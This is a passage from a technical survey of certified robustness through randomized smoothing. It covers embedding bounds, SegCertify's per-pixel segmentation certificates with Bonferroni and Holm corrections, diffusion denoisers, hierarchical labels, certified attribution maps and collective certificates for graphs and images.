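Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved that a perturbation of length ε moves the mean embedding by at most

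√(2/π) · ε/σ ≈ 0.80 ε/σ.

This holds for every input and any number of dimensions, with no factor of 3. For ε = σ, center smoothing gives a smaller limit only if about 87% of the noisy embeddings lie within 0.27 of the chosen one. That may be hard to achieve if noise scatters the embeddings in many directions, because R includes all of this scatter, while averaging removes most of it. But the mean's bound works only for Euclidean distance and doesn't improve when the noisy embeddings are close together.

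Pautov and colleagues use their bound to certify a class. Their classifier averages the embeddings of a few labelled examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The class can't change until the smoothed embedding crosses the boundary halfway between the two nearest averages, c₁ and c₂. From a smoothed embedding g, the distance to this boundary is

(‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

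where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Dividing it by 0.80/σ gives the certified input radius. The published formula has the square of ‖c₂ − c₁‖ in the denominator, which would overstate the radius for averages less than 1 apart.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, also average unit-length embeddings, but they take account of how well the noisy ones agree. Let s be the average cosine similarity between the noisy embeddings and the base model's embedding of the original image. After any perturbation of length up to ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding and that same original embedding is at least

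2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that this is positive. The formula is the bound for a mean, applied to the cosine similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. If s = 0.9 and ε = σ/2, the similarity stays above 0.75.

They tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and measured the largest perturbation at which the similarity was certain to stay above 0.5. For CLIP with σ = 0.5, the average was 0.10. Adding a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it raised the average to 0.46. A similarity of 0.5 still allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees, which may be enough to change the result of a search. Xia and colleagues therefore also derive a certificate for the top search result, with a radius that depends on how far that result is ahead of the alternatives.

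Their certificate compares the smoothed embedding under attack with the base model's embedding of the unaltered image. A user who receives a possibly altered image doesn't have the unaltered image's embedding, so they can't compute the bound. Center smoothing avoids this problem because, like median smoothing, it compares two outputs of the same smoothed model.

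## Fix each pixel's label or abstain

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, car or person. Center smoothing can certify the whole label map at once, but a small certified distance may still let an attack erase a faraway pedestrian. The alternative is to certify each pixel's label separately and return no label where certification fails. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into SegCertify, the first such algorithm to work on large segmentation models.

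### Why the direct approaches fail

The simplest approach, which treats the whole label map as a single class and uses the certificate for classifiers, is likely to fail on large images because changing one pixel's label changes the class. An image from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has about 2.1 million pixels. Suppose that noise changed each pixel's label on only one noisy copy in a million, independently of the other pixels. The label map would then be unchanged on only 12% of the copies, but the certificate requires the same map on more than half. Real models are much less stable, especially at the edges of objects.

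Another approach is to certify every pixel separately, using the same noisy copies for all of them, and to report the smallest radius for the whole image. If one pixel's leading class has a probability of 0.51, that radius is at most 0.025σ, and if the procedure abstains on any pixel, the image has no certificate.

Sampling errors also add up across pixels. With a failure probability of 0.001 for each pixel, about 2,100 of the 2.1 million certificates could be wrong. Keeping the failure probability at 0.001 for the whole image means limiting it to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each pixel, which takes many more noisy copies.

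### How SegCertify works

SegCertify lets unstable pixels go without a label, so they no longer affect the rest. The user sets a threshold τ of at least 0.5 and below 1. The smoothed model returns a pixel's most likely class if the probability of that class is above τ, and abstains otherwise. The algorithm estimates this in four steps:

1. It runs the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, 10 in the image experiments, and takes each pixel's most frequent class as a guess.
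2. It runs the base model on a fresh batch of n copies and counts how often each pixel receives the guessed class.
3. For each pixel, it computes a p-value, the chance of a count at least this high if the true probability were exactly τ.
4. It returns the guessed class where the p-value is small enough, allowing for the number of pixels, and abstains elsewhere.

If the first step picks the wrong class for a pixel, the method normally just abstains on that pixel, because a class that isn't the most likely has a probability of at most one half and will almost never pass the test.

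The radius follows from the event bound. If a pixel's class has a probability above τ, then after a perturbation of length ε the probability is still above Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ε/σ). This is at least one half as long as ε is no more than

σΦ⁻¹(τ).

For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17. Raising τ to 0.95 increases it to 0.41 but leaves more pixels without a label. Every labelled pixel has the same radius, so no single perturbation of that length can change any of their majority classes. A perturbation of length 0.17 is very small for an image of this size, enough to change about 1,850 of the 6.3 million colour values by one step out of 255.

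### Two million tests at once

Statisticians call this a multiple-testing problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of tests, so for a Cityscapes image a pixel's p-value must be below 0.001/2,097,152, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pixels can still meet this threshold because p-values shrink quickly when the copies agree. If a class has a probability of 0.75, the chance that it appears on all 100 copies is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

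At τ = 0.75, a pixel passes if at least 98 of its 100 copies agree, whereas 89 would be enough if it were the only pixel tested. At τ = 0.95, a pixel needs at least 419 copies to pass, even if they all agree. Fischer and colleagues used 500, which allows one copy to disagree. With 300 copies, no pixel can pass once τ exceeds about 0.93, which explains why accuracy in their 300-copy experiment fell gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

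The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001/N, where N is the number of pixels, the next with 0.001/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose m pixels should not receive a label. When the first of them is tested, at most N − m others have passed, so the threshold is at most 0.001/m. The chance that any of the m pixels has a p-value below 0.001/m is at most m × 0.001/m = 0.001, so the chance of wrongly labelling any pixel is also at most 0.001. Like Bonferroni's, this argument doesn't assume that pixels are independent, which matters because neighbouring pixels share much of the same noise.

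In the Cityscapes example, once about 77% of the pixels have passed, the Holm limit is loose enough to accept a pixel when 97 of its 100 copies agree. The practical gain over Bonferroni was small. In Fischer and colleagues' Cityscapes experiments, replacing Holm with Bonferroni raised the abstention rate by 1.7 percentage points in one setting and by at most 0.3 points in the others. They found no measurable difference on their other dataset. The Holm correction takes only 0.1 seconds per image, so there is little reason not to use it.

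The number of copies matters more. A pixel whose class has a true probability of 0.95 is far above τ = 0.75, but with 100 copies it reaches the required 98 agreeing copies only 12% of the time. With 1,000 copies, about 83% agreement would be enough. Many abstentions may therefore come from the small sample rather than the threshold.

Fischer and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 100 components, one of which had five times the error rate of the others. Treating the whole output as one class failed almost as soon as there were any errors, and certifying each component separately failed completely once the weak component became too unreliable. SegCertify still certified most components, but with 100 copies it certified fewer as the ordinary error rate approached 10%. This was probably because the test required about 93 copies to agree. Fischer and colleagues attribute it mainly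 to wrong guesses in the first batch, but a class that is right 90% of the time almost never loses a vote among 100 copies. With 1,000 copies in each batch, the problem disappeared.

Users can also tolerate some wrong certificates. If up to 0.1% of the pixels may be wrong, the simplest correction raises the limit for each p-value to about 10⁻⁶, and 94 agreeing copies are enough. But 0.1% of a Cityscapes image is about 2,100 pixels, enough to cover an entire pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 70 tall.

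In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues avoid accumulating errors by making one statistical statement about all of a network's output scores. With 8,000 random perturbations per image, they can show with 99.7% confidence that the scores stay within computed limits for at least 99.9% of perturbations. Like Liu and colleagues' test of YOLO detectors, this guarantee covers only perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, whereas SegCertify's covers every perturbation within the radius.

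### An attack can still cause abstentions

Fischer and colleagues' theorem states that the smoothed model's output for a labelled pixel is exactly the same at every perturbed image within the radius. Their proof shows only that the pixel's class keeps a probability above one half, which is weaker because the smoothed model doesn't return a class unless its probability is above τ.

Suppose a pixel is "road" with probability 0.76 and τ is 0.75. After a perturbation of length 0.1 at σ = 0.25, the event bound guarantees a probability of only 0.62. "Road" is still the majority class, but the smoothed model may abstain. The proof still guarantees that a labelled pixel never switches to a different class, because any other class has a probability below one half, too low to pass the threshold.

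To rule out an abstention anywhere within the radius, the original probability would have to exceed

Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)),

which is 0.91 for τ = 0.75. Alternatively, the system could return the majority class under attack without applying the threshold, and the theorem would then hold for labelled pixels as stated.

The distinction matters to a system that must act on the labels. An attacker who can't change a pixel's label from "person" to "road" may still be able to remove the label. A car could guard against missing labels by treating every unlabelled pixel as an obstacle, but the attacker could then make it stop.

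The certificate is still useful to a system that doesn't know whether someone has altered the image it receives. If the smoothed model returns "person" for a pixel and any alteration was within the radius, then "person" is also that pixel's majority class in the original image. An abstention gives no such information.

### Results on images and three-dimensional objects

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, and 100 from Pascal Context, which has more varied photographs and 59 classes. Their base model was HRNet, a large segmentation network they trained on images with noise of σ = 0.25. The failure probability was 0.001 per image. In some tests they halved the image's height and width after adding the noise, ran the model, and enlarged the result to full size before certifying it.

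Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then mean IoU, then the share of pixels without a label. Mean IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes and images, so small classes count as much as large ones.

| Model | Radius | Cityscapes | Pascal Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 97% / 81% / 0% | 77% / 42% / 0% |
| Trained on noise, not smoothed | none | 91% / 57% / 0% | 53% / 18% / 0% |
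| SegCertify, full size, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% / 59% / 11% | 55% / 22% / 22% |
| SegCertify, half size, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% / 54% / 6% | 48% / 16% / 9% |
| SegCertify, full size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 34% / 6% / 40% | 17% / 3% / 41% |
| SegCertify, half size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 86% / 54% / 10% | 36% / 10% / 21% |
| SegCertify, half size, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% / 49% / 16% | 30% / 9% / 44% |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from training on noise, which reduced mean IoU on Cityscapes from 81% to 57%. Smoothing then raised it slightly, to 59%, partly because abstaining on a wrongly labelled pixel removes it from the predicted region of a class it doesn't belong to. Fischer and colleagues found that the abstentions fell mostly on pixels that the model would have mislabelled or that don't count toward the score.

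Halving the image size makes a large difference at σ = 0.5. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise level to 0.25, the level the model was trained on. The certificate remains valid because the image is resized after the noise is added.

The certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if the system returns majority classes. But the reported mean IoU can be higher than the mean IoU under attack, because an attack may give wrong labels to pixels that had none. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels, of which 900 have the right label and 100 have no label, and 500 background pixels around it also have no label. The reported IoU is 900/1,000 = 0.90. The certificate doesn't rule out an attack that labels those 500 background pixels "car", which would lower the IoU to 900/1,500 = 0.60.

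On one graphics card, SegCertify took 93 seconds for a full-size Cityscapes image with 100 copies, compared with 0.5 seconds for the undefended model. Computing p-values took about 30 seconds, and running the base model took most of the rest. With 500 copies of a half-size image, SegCertify took 229 seconds. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' method for classifiers, it has no separate, faster prediction procedure, although users can run it with fewer copies and a higher failure probability. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) consider smoothing unusable where a system needs labels within a second. They report that their networks, which have built-in limits on sensitivity, are about 600 times faster.

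The method also works on objects represented as sets of points. ShapeNet contains three-dimensional objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, and the task is to assign each of an object's 2,048 points to the correct part. Fischer and colleagues scaled each object so that its furthest point was 1 unit from the centre, then added noise to the points' positions. Some models also received the direction of the surface at each point, which neither the noise nor the attacker could change.

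With these directions, the undefended model had an accuracy of 91%. SegCertify reached 78% at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 16% of the points. Without the directions, its accuracy fell to 62% and its abstention rate rose to 32%. Noise does more harm here than in photographs because a point that moves far enough lies on a different part of the object, so its correct label may change.

SegCertify can also certify against rotations by sampling random rotations instead of random shifts. It reached 69% accuracy against rotations of up to about 5 degrees, compared with 77% for the base model without smoothing. Fischer and colleagues hadn't trained the base model to handle rotations.

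### Removing the noise first

Much of the loss comes from training on noise, so a denoiser is an obvious remedy. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) put a ready-made diffusion model in front of an ordinary segmentation model, as Carlini and colleagues had done for classifiers, and ran SegCertify on the combination.

The denoiser makes the biggest difference for models trained without noise. On full-size Cityscapes images at σ = 0.25, it raised an ordinary HRNet's certified accuracy from 18% to 58%. When the segmentation model worked on images reduced to a quarter of their height and width, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 34% to 78%. Denoising the image in a single step worked better than the diffusion model's usual series of small steps, which sometimes removed real objects, such as a flower pot and a person reading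 in one photograph.

Laousy and colleagues also tried a larger and more modern segmentation model, a vision transformer. They report that, averaged over both image collections and three noise levels, it improved on SegCertify by 21 percentage points in accuracy and 14 in mean IoU. But this average compares their method with SegCertify on full-size images, where heavy noise ruins the results. Fischer and colleagues' half-size results are much better:

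| Method | Radius | Cityscapes accuracy | Pascal Context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained HRNet, full size | 0.17 | 88% | 55% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.17 | 77% | 67% |
| Noise-trained HRNet, half size | 0.34 | 86% | 36% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.34 | 65% | 54% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 0.67 | 47% | 28% |
| Noise-trained HRNet, half size, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 82% | 30% |

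On Cityscapes, shrinking the image worked better than the diffusion model at every radius, probably because this diffusion model accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels. A street scene 2,048 pixels wide has to shrink to an eighth of its width, which reduces a pedestrian's width from 30 pixels to about 4. Pascal Context images lose much less detail, and there the diffusion model helped at the two smaller radii. Part of that gain comes from the transformer, which is also more accurate than HRNet without any attack (85% against 77%).

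The denoiser increased the running time for a full-size Cityscapes image from 93 to 131 seconds. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied the same combination to five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies. They report high certified Dice scores even for heavily perturbed images. The Dice score measures the overlap between two regions as twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas.

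### Returning a coarser label

If a pixel is labelled "car" on 55% of the noisy copies and "truck" on 43%, SegCertify abstains, although the label is a type of vehicle on 98% of them. The method in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) returns the coarser label in such cases. It arranges the classes in a tree in which, for example, "car" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle".

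Their algorithm uses the first 10 noisy copies to choose a level of the tree for each pixel. It averages the probabilities that the model gives to each class, measures the gap between the top two, and chooses a coarser level when the gap is smaller. It then runs SegCertify's test on fresh copies, after replacing each label with its group at the chosen level. The test needs fresh copies because reusing the ones that determined the level would invalidate the result. The event bound still applies, because "this pixel is some kind of vehicle" is also a yes-or-no property.

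Accuracy alone would reward a model that labelled everything "obstacle", so Anani and colleagues score the labels by how much information they give. A correct label that covers G of the C original classes earns

1 − log(G)/log(C).

An exact label scores 1. With 19 classes, a group of four classes scores 0.53 and a group of all 19 scores 0. The table gives the results for 200 images from each dataset at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. ACDC contains street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, and COCO-Stuff has 171 classes.

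| Collection | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, with coarser labels | Score, SegCertify | Score, with coarser labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pascal Context | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The method labels noticeably more pixels but adds little information by this score. The small gains may also be slightly overstated, because Anani and colleagues chose the gaps between levels by searching for the best score on the first 100 test images, which also count toward the results in the table.

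However, the score may not reflect what a user needs. The label "obstacle" is almost as useful as an exact class when a car is deciding whether it can drive over a patch of road, but much less useful for predicting what the obstacle will do next. In Cityscapes, some unstable pixels switched between "person" and "building". The only label that covers both is "obstacle", which doesn't distinguish a person who may step into the road from a building.

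### Where the abstentions fall

An abstention rate of 7% is acceptable if the unlabeled pixels are scattered along the edge of the pavement, but not if they cover the pedestrians. Anani and colleagues measured SegCertify's abstention rate separately for pixels near a boundary between two true labels and for all other pixels.

| Collection | Near a boundary | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% |
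| ACDC | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Pascal Context | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| COCO-Stuff | 26.4% | 20.5% |

In Cityscapes, the abstention rate near boundaries was almost four times the rate elsewhere, the largest ratio among the four datasets. The overall rate was 7.3%, which implies that about 15% of pixels were near a boundary and that they accounted for roughly 40% of abstentions. Coarser labels reduced the rate near boundaries from 19.3% to 13.7%, about the same proportional reduction as elsewhere.

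Some of these abstentions are harmless. The exact boundary between a building and the sky rarely matters, and even people may disagree about it by a few pixels. But most of a small object can lie near its boundary. If a pedestrian is treated as a rectangle 30 pixels wide and 70 tall, about three-quarters of the pixels are within 10 pixels of the edge. Abstaining that close to the edge affects only the outline of a large building, but it can leave most of a distant person unlabeled.

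SegCertify abstained on 7% of all Cityscapes pixels, but its average abstention rate across classes was 21%. Certified accuracy fell from 89% to 65% when every class counted equally. Roads, buildings and other large regions dominate the average over pixels, so it hides the higher abstention rates of less common classes. With τ = 0.95, the average abstention rate across classes rose to 31%.

These figures don't show how many whole objects go missing. A useful test would count the pedestrians who keep a certified label on at least a certain share of their pixels, since a planner may need only part of a person to detect that someone is there. Collective certificates, which count how many of a group's labels survive one shared attack, could give a stronger guarantee here than adding up the pixels certified separately.

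### Certified maps of what influenced a decision

An attribution map shows how much each pixel influenced a classifier's decision. A tiny perturbation can change the map completely while the predicted class stays the same. Earlier certificates gave a single number for the whole map, such as the minimum overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* instead labels the top K% of pixels by score "important" and the rest "not important". This turns the map into a two-class segmentation, so SegCertify can certify each pixel's label or abstain.

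The experiments covered 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images, σ = 0.15 and a radius of 0.10. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RISE gave the best overall results. LRP traces the classifier's output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels when applied to the input image.

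A stable map isn't necessarily informative. On one classifier, two gradient methods had the highest certification rates when applied to the network's last layer, but only because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. A second test placed four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and checked whether the certified important pixels fell in the right image. The two gradient methods did no better than chance, while RISE, LRP and a related masking method were almost always right when K was 10%.

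The certification rate can also be high when the map contains no information. If K is 5% and noise shuffles the ranking at random, each pixel is still "not important" on 95% of the copies, well above τ = 0.75. With 100 copies of a 224 by 224 image, about 44% of the pixels would then pass the Bonferroni test. For small K, the share of pixels certified as important is therefore a better measure than the share certified overall.

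## Count the predictions that survive one shared attack

SegCertify tests each pixel against the perturbation that is worst for that pixel. But an attacker who wants to hide both a pedestrian on the left of an image and a traffic sign on the right must use a single perturbation, and one that hides the pedestrian may not affect the sign. A collective certificate accounts for this by giving a lower bound on how many predictions stay the same under any one perturbation within the input radius.

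*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) derived the first such certificate, for models that label the nodes of a graph. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other models, including those that label images.

### Why one perturbation may not be enough

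Suppose a model makes two predictions, one that depends only on the left half of the image and one that depends only on the right half. Changing either prediction takes a perturbation of length 1 in its half. Squared lengths add up across separate parts of an image, so each prediction an attack changes uses up 1 unit of the total squared length the attack is allowed.

With a total budget of 1.5 (a length of 1.22), the attacker can change either prediction, so separate certificates guarantee neither. Changing both would require a budget of 2, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction survives.

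The collective count is never lower than the separate count, because a prediction that survives every perturbation also survives the one the attacker picks, but it is often no higher. An ordinary smoothing certificate gives each prediction one radius that applies in every direction. If one pixel has a radius of 0.2 and another 0.3, the certificates don't rule out a perturbation of length 0.3 that changes both. Combining certificates of this kind therefore gives the same count as certifying the pixels separately. The collective count can be higher only if the certificates show that different predictions are sensitive to different parts of the input.

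### Predictions that see only part of a graph

In a graph neural network, each node's predicted label depends on the nodes around it. A two-layer network uses only nodes up to two links away, which make up the node's receptive field. Schuchardt and colleagues call such a model strictly local because changes outside the receptive field cannot affect the prediction.

The collective certificate was tested on citation networks such as Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes, 3,668 links and six classes. An attacker may change each node's yes-or-no attributes. The smoothed model adds or deletes attributes at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, and its ordinary certificate gives the smallest number of changes that might alter each node's predicted label. The collective certificate then searches for the worst way to distribute a fixed number of changes over the graph. A node counts as lost only if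 enough of the changes fall inside its own receptive field.

For deleted attributes on Citeseer, the average certified radius rose from 7.18 to 351.73 deletions. A typical node's label may survive far fewer than 351 deletions, because Schuchardt and colleagues weight each number of deletions by the share of nodes still certified at that number. A small share of nodes certified for many deletions can therefore raise the average a great deal. If every node were certified up to 10 deletions and only a tenth of them up to 1,000, the average would be 455. The improvement is still large. On another citation network, Cora-ML, where attackers could also delete links, separate certificates covered half of the nodes for at most 6 attribute deletions, while the collective certificate covered half for up to 39.

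For this kind of smoothing, the exact version of the certificate is the best possible one that uses only the noisy predictions' probabilities and the receptive fields. But it gives no advantage if every prediction depends on the whole input, or if an attacker can add links, since a new link can bring any node into another's receptive field.

### Different noise for different regions

In most image models, a pixel's label may depend on the whole image but depends mostly on what is nearby, which Schuchardt and colleagues call soft locality. Their localized smoothing uses this to certify predictions. It divides the image into a grid and smooths the labels in each cell separately, adding little noise to that cell and more to distant ones. This preserves the nearby detail the model needs and makes it hard to change the label by altering distant parts of the image.

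Let σ_d be the noise level for input value d, and let q be the probability of the pixel's most likely label under this noise. The label survives every perturbation δ for which

Σ w_d · δ_d² < η, where w_d = 1/σ_d² and η = (Φ⁻¹(q))².

The sum runs over all input values. If the noise level is the same everywhere, the condition reduces to the ordinary radius, σΦ⁻¹(q).

In one example, an image has two halves, and each pixel's label is predicted with a noise level of 0.15 in the pixel's own half and 1.0 in the other. If a label has Φ⁻¹(q) = 3, an attacker can change it with a perturbation of length 0.45 in the pixel's own half, but needs a length of 3 in the other. To change both this label and a similar one in the opposite half, the attacker does best to split the budget equally between the halves and needs a total length of 0.63. With a budget between 0.45 and 0.63, the attacker can therefore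 change either label but not both.

For a whole image, a computer finds the attacker's best division of the budget. Let b_d be the squared change to input value d, and let t_n be 1 if prediction n survives and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

minimise Σ t_n

subject to Σ w_d⁽ⁿ⁾ b_d ≥ (1 − t_n) η⁽ⁿ⁾ for every prediction n, and Σ b_d ≤ ε².

The first condition lets t_n be 0 only if the attacker has perturbed the input enough where prediction n is sensitive. The last condition keeps the total perturbation within the input radius. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program because the b_d can be any non-negative numbers, while each t_n must be 0 or 1.

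Such programs can take very long to solve, so Schuchardt and colleagues let each t_n take any value between 0 and 1. This also lets the attacker break half a prediction, for example, so the minimum cannot rise and remains a valid lower bound. In the example with a budget of 1.5 and two predictions that each take 1 to break, the relaxed minimum is 0.5. Since the number of survivors is a whole number, at least one prediction survives.

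The relaxation can greatly overestimate how many predictions an attack breaks when many of them depend on the same region. If 100 labels in one cell each take 1 unit of the attack budget to change and the budget is 0.9, none of them can change, but the relaxed program would count each as 90% broken. The method therefore first sets aside every prediction that would survive even if the attacker used the whole budget where that prediction is most sensitive.

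Grouping keeps the program small. All input values in a cell share one budget variable, and all labels in a cell share the same noisy copies. The method also sorts the values of η within each cell into bins and rounds them down, so one t can stand for many pixels without overstating their robustness. A half-size Cityscapes image has about 520,000 pixels and 1.6 million colour values, so the program would need about 2.1 million variables without grouping. With 24 cells and 2,048 bins per cell, it needs about 49,000.

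Users can restrict the count to any group of predictions, such as the pixels of one pedestrian. The result is the number of labels that survive, without identifying them. The method helps little with a small object. If all of the object's pixels lie in one cell, they share the same weights, so the attacker has no reason to split the budget and the collective count equals the separate count. The method is more useful for showing that one perturbation can't erase several pedestrians in different parts of the street.

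### Results on images

Schuchardt and colleagues ran their main image tests on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, reduced to 166 by 250 pixels, with a U-Net segmentation network. They compared localized smoothing with SegCertify by mean IoU and by the average certified radius of the labels, counting wrong or missing labels as zero. They also improved SegCertify by giving each pixel its own radius instead of a common one.

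They first made U-Net strictly local by cutting each image into a 2 × 2 grid and processing each quarter with the rest blacked out. Collective certification then left mean IoU unchanged and raised the average radius by up to "22.4 p.p.", which probably means 0.224 because the radius is a length. Four independent quarters can at most double the perturbation length an attacker needs, because changing a label in every quarter takes at most four times the squared length.

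With an ordinary U-Net, a 3 × 5 grid and noise levels between 0.15 and 1.0, the longest perturbation against which any label had a certificate was 0.45 when pixels were certified separately and 1.15 with the linear program. The shorter limit probably comes from sampling. With 10,240 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.01 for the whole image, even a pixel whose label never changes gets a radius of only about 3σ, or 0.45 at σ = 0.15. Under the noise levels in this test, an attacker who spread the perturbation evenly over all 15 cells would need a length of about 1.1 to break the most stable labels everywhere, close to the reported 1.15. The certified share reaches zero at 0.45 and 1.15, so few labels may have a certificate just below those lengths.

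Localized smoothing could give up its gain in radius for higher accuracy. With noise of σ = 0.1 everywhere, the smoothed U-Net had a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24. Localized smoothing with noise levels from 0.09 to 0.2 reached about 52.4% and 0.25.

However, both methods used 10,240 noisy copies per pixel in this comparison. Localized smoothing needs a separate set of copies for each of the 15 cells, so it ran the model 15 times as often. When SegCertify also ran the model 153,600 times, most of localized smoothing's advantage disappeared. The table shows where localized smoothing still gave the better combination of accuracy and radius.

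| Model and images | Copies per pixel, localized smoothing | Copies per pixel, SegCertify | Where localized smoothing did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 10,240 | 10,240 | Mean IoU above 35.3% |
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 10,240 | 153,600 | Mean IoU of 52.4–57.8% or above 60.8% |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 153,600 | 153,600 | Mean IoU of 21% or less |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 6,400 | 153,600 | Mean IoU of 11% or less |

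More copies help SegCertify partly because they raise the sampling limit. By the same calculation, 153,600 copies allow a radius of about 3.7σ instead of 3σ, even without collective reasoning. The strictly local model doesn't have this problem, because the predictions in each quarter don't depend on the other quarters and one set of noisy copies can be used for all four.

Localized smoothing did worse on Cityscapes, where it lost at any useful level of accuracy even with 24 times as many runs. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three explanations: they trained DeepLabv3 with equal noise instead of localized noise, the distance between grid cells may be a poor guide to what the network uses, and DeepLabv3 is designed to draw on a wide area around each pixel. They did not test which of these mattered most.

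Solving the linear program takes up little of the computing time. For U-Net, the 153,600 runs took 70 seconds per image, and solving the program took 1.8 seconds. For DeepLabv3, the runs took 20 minutes, and solving the program took under three seconds.

### Results on Citeseer

Graphs suit localized smoothing better, because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, so a node's neighbours help predict its label. Schuchardt and colleagues used APPNP, a network that draws on the whole graph but gives more weight to closely connected nodes. They divided the Citeseer graph into five clusters. When classifying a node, they randomly deleted more attributes in clusters with fewer links to that node's cluster.

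Both methods used 500,000 noisy copies in total, so localized smoothing had only 100,000 for each cluster. Against attackers who delete attributes, its average certified radii were still up to three times as large as with equal noise, and its best accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher. The higher accuracy was unexpected. Schuchardt and colleagues think deleting distant attributes may act as a kind of regularization that stops the model from relying on irrelevant details.

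For graphs, part of the larger radius comes from a new certificate for each node, based on the mean and variance of the model's class scores, rather than from counting predictions collectively. This certificate beat the earlier one even with equal noise and no linear program. In one comparison, simply adding up the separate certificates gave localized smoothing the higher certified accuracy for up to 15 deletions. The linear program improved the result noticeably from 5 deletions upwards and extended it to larger attacks.

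The results for added attributes were mixed. Localized smoothing kept a smaller advantage with APPNP on Citeseer. But with a six-layer network, or with APPNP on Cora-ML, some models with equal noise had larger certified radii. The new certificate is weak against additions because most attributes are absent, so protecting against them would require adding many attributes at random, which would swamp the real ones.

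### Center smoothing on the same task

Center smoothing can also bound the number of labels that change, if the distance between two label maps is the number of pixels where they differ. In the Pascal-VOC test with the strictly local U-Net, it did worse than both SegCertify and localized smoothing. For every center smoothing setting, each of the other two methods had a setting with a better combination of mean IoU and average radius.

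The scoring counted SegCertify's missing labels as errors, so they gave it no advantage. It was harsh on center smoothing in one respect, because that method bounds how many labels can change but not which ones. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore had to assume that the attacker changes correct labels first.

Center smoothing can give a weaker guarantee than a majority vote at each pixel. Suppose each pixel has the wrong label on 3% of noisy copies, independently of the other pixels. A majority vote removes these errors and gives every pixel a certified radius of 1.88σ. Center smoothing returns one of the noisy label maps, with 3% of its labels wrong. Two such maps differ at about 6% of pixels, and the certified distance is three times that, or 18%. Even for a tiny perturbation, the certificate guarantees only that 97% − 18% = 79% of the labels are correct.

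For a perturbation of length 2σ, the order reverses. Separate certificates cover none of the pixels, but center smoothing still guarantees about 79%, because nearly all of the noisy maps are about equally far from the map it returns. Center smoothing uses how labels vary together, and separate certificates do not. In real images, errors tend to occur together along the edges of objects, so this case favours center smoothing more than most do.

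The experiment therefore supports voting on each pixel when the aim is to preserve as many labels as possible. However, it is a single test on small images, using center smoothing's default settings, including the factor of 3. It provides no evidence about large images or distances such as IoU, which were the main focus of Kumar and Goldstein's argument against certifying pixels separately.

### Collective certificates since 2023

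Later work has mostly applied the idea to other attacks. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who adds new nodes to a graph, each with a limited number of links. The original graph certificate doesn't cover this attack because the new links enlarge the receptive fields.

The smoothed model deletes nodes and links at random, so a new node can influence a prediction only if a whole path between them survives. The certificate covers the worst case, in which any influence changes the base model's answer. A prediction is safe if the chance of influence is less than half the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. Suppose the gap is 0.8, so the chance must stay below 0.4, and each direct link has a 9% chance of carrying influence. Ignoring longer paths, the attacker needs at least six direct links to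 break the prediction, because five give a chance of 1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38 and six give 1 − 0.91⁶ = 0.43.

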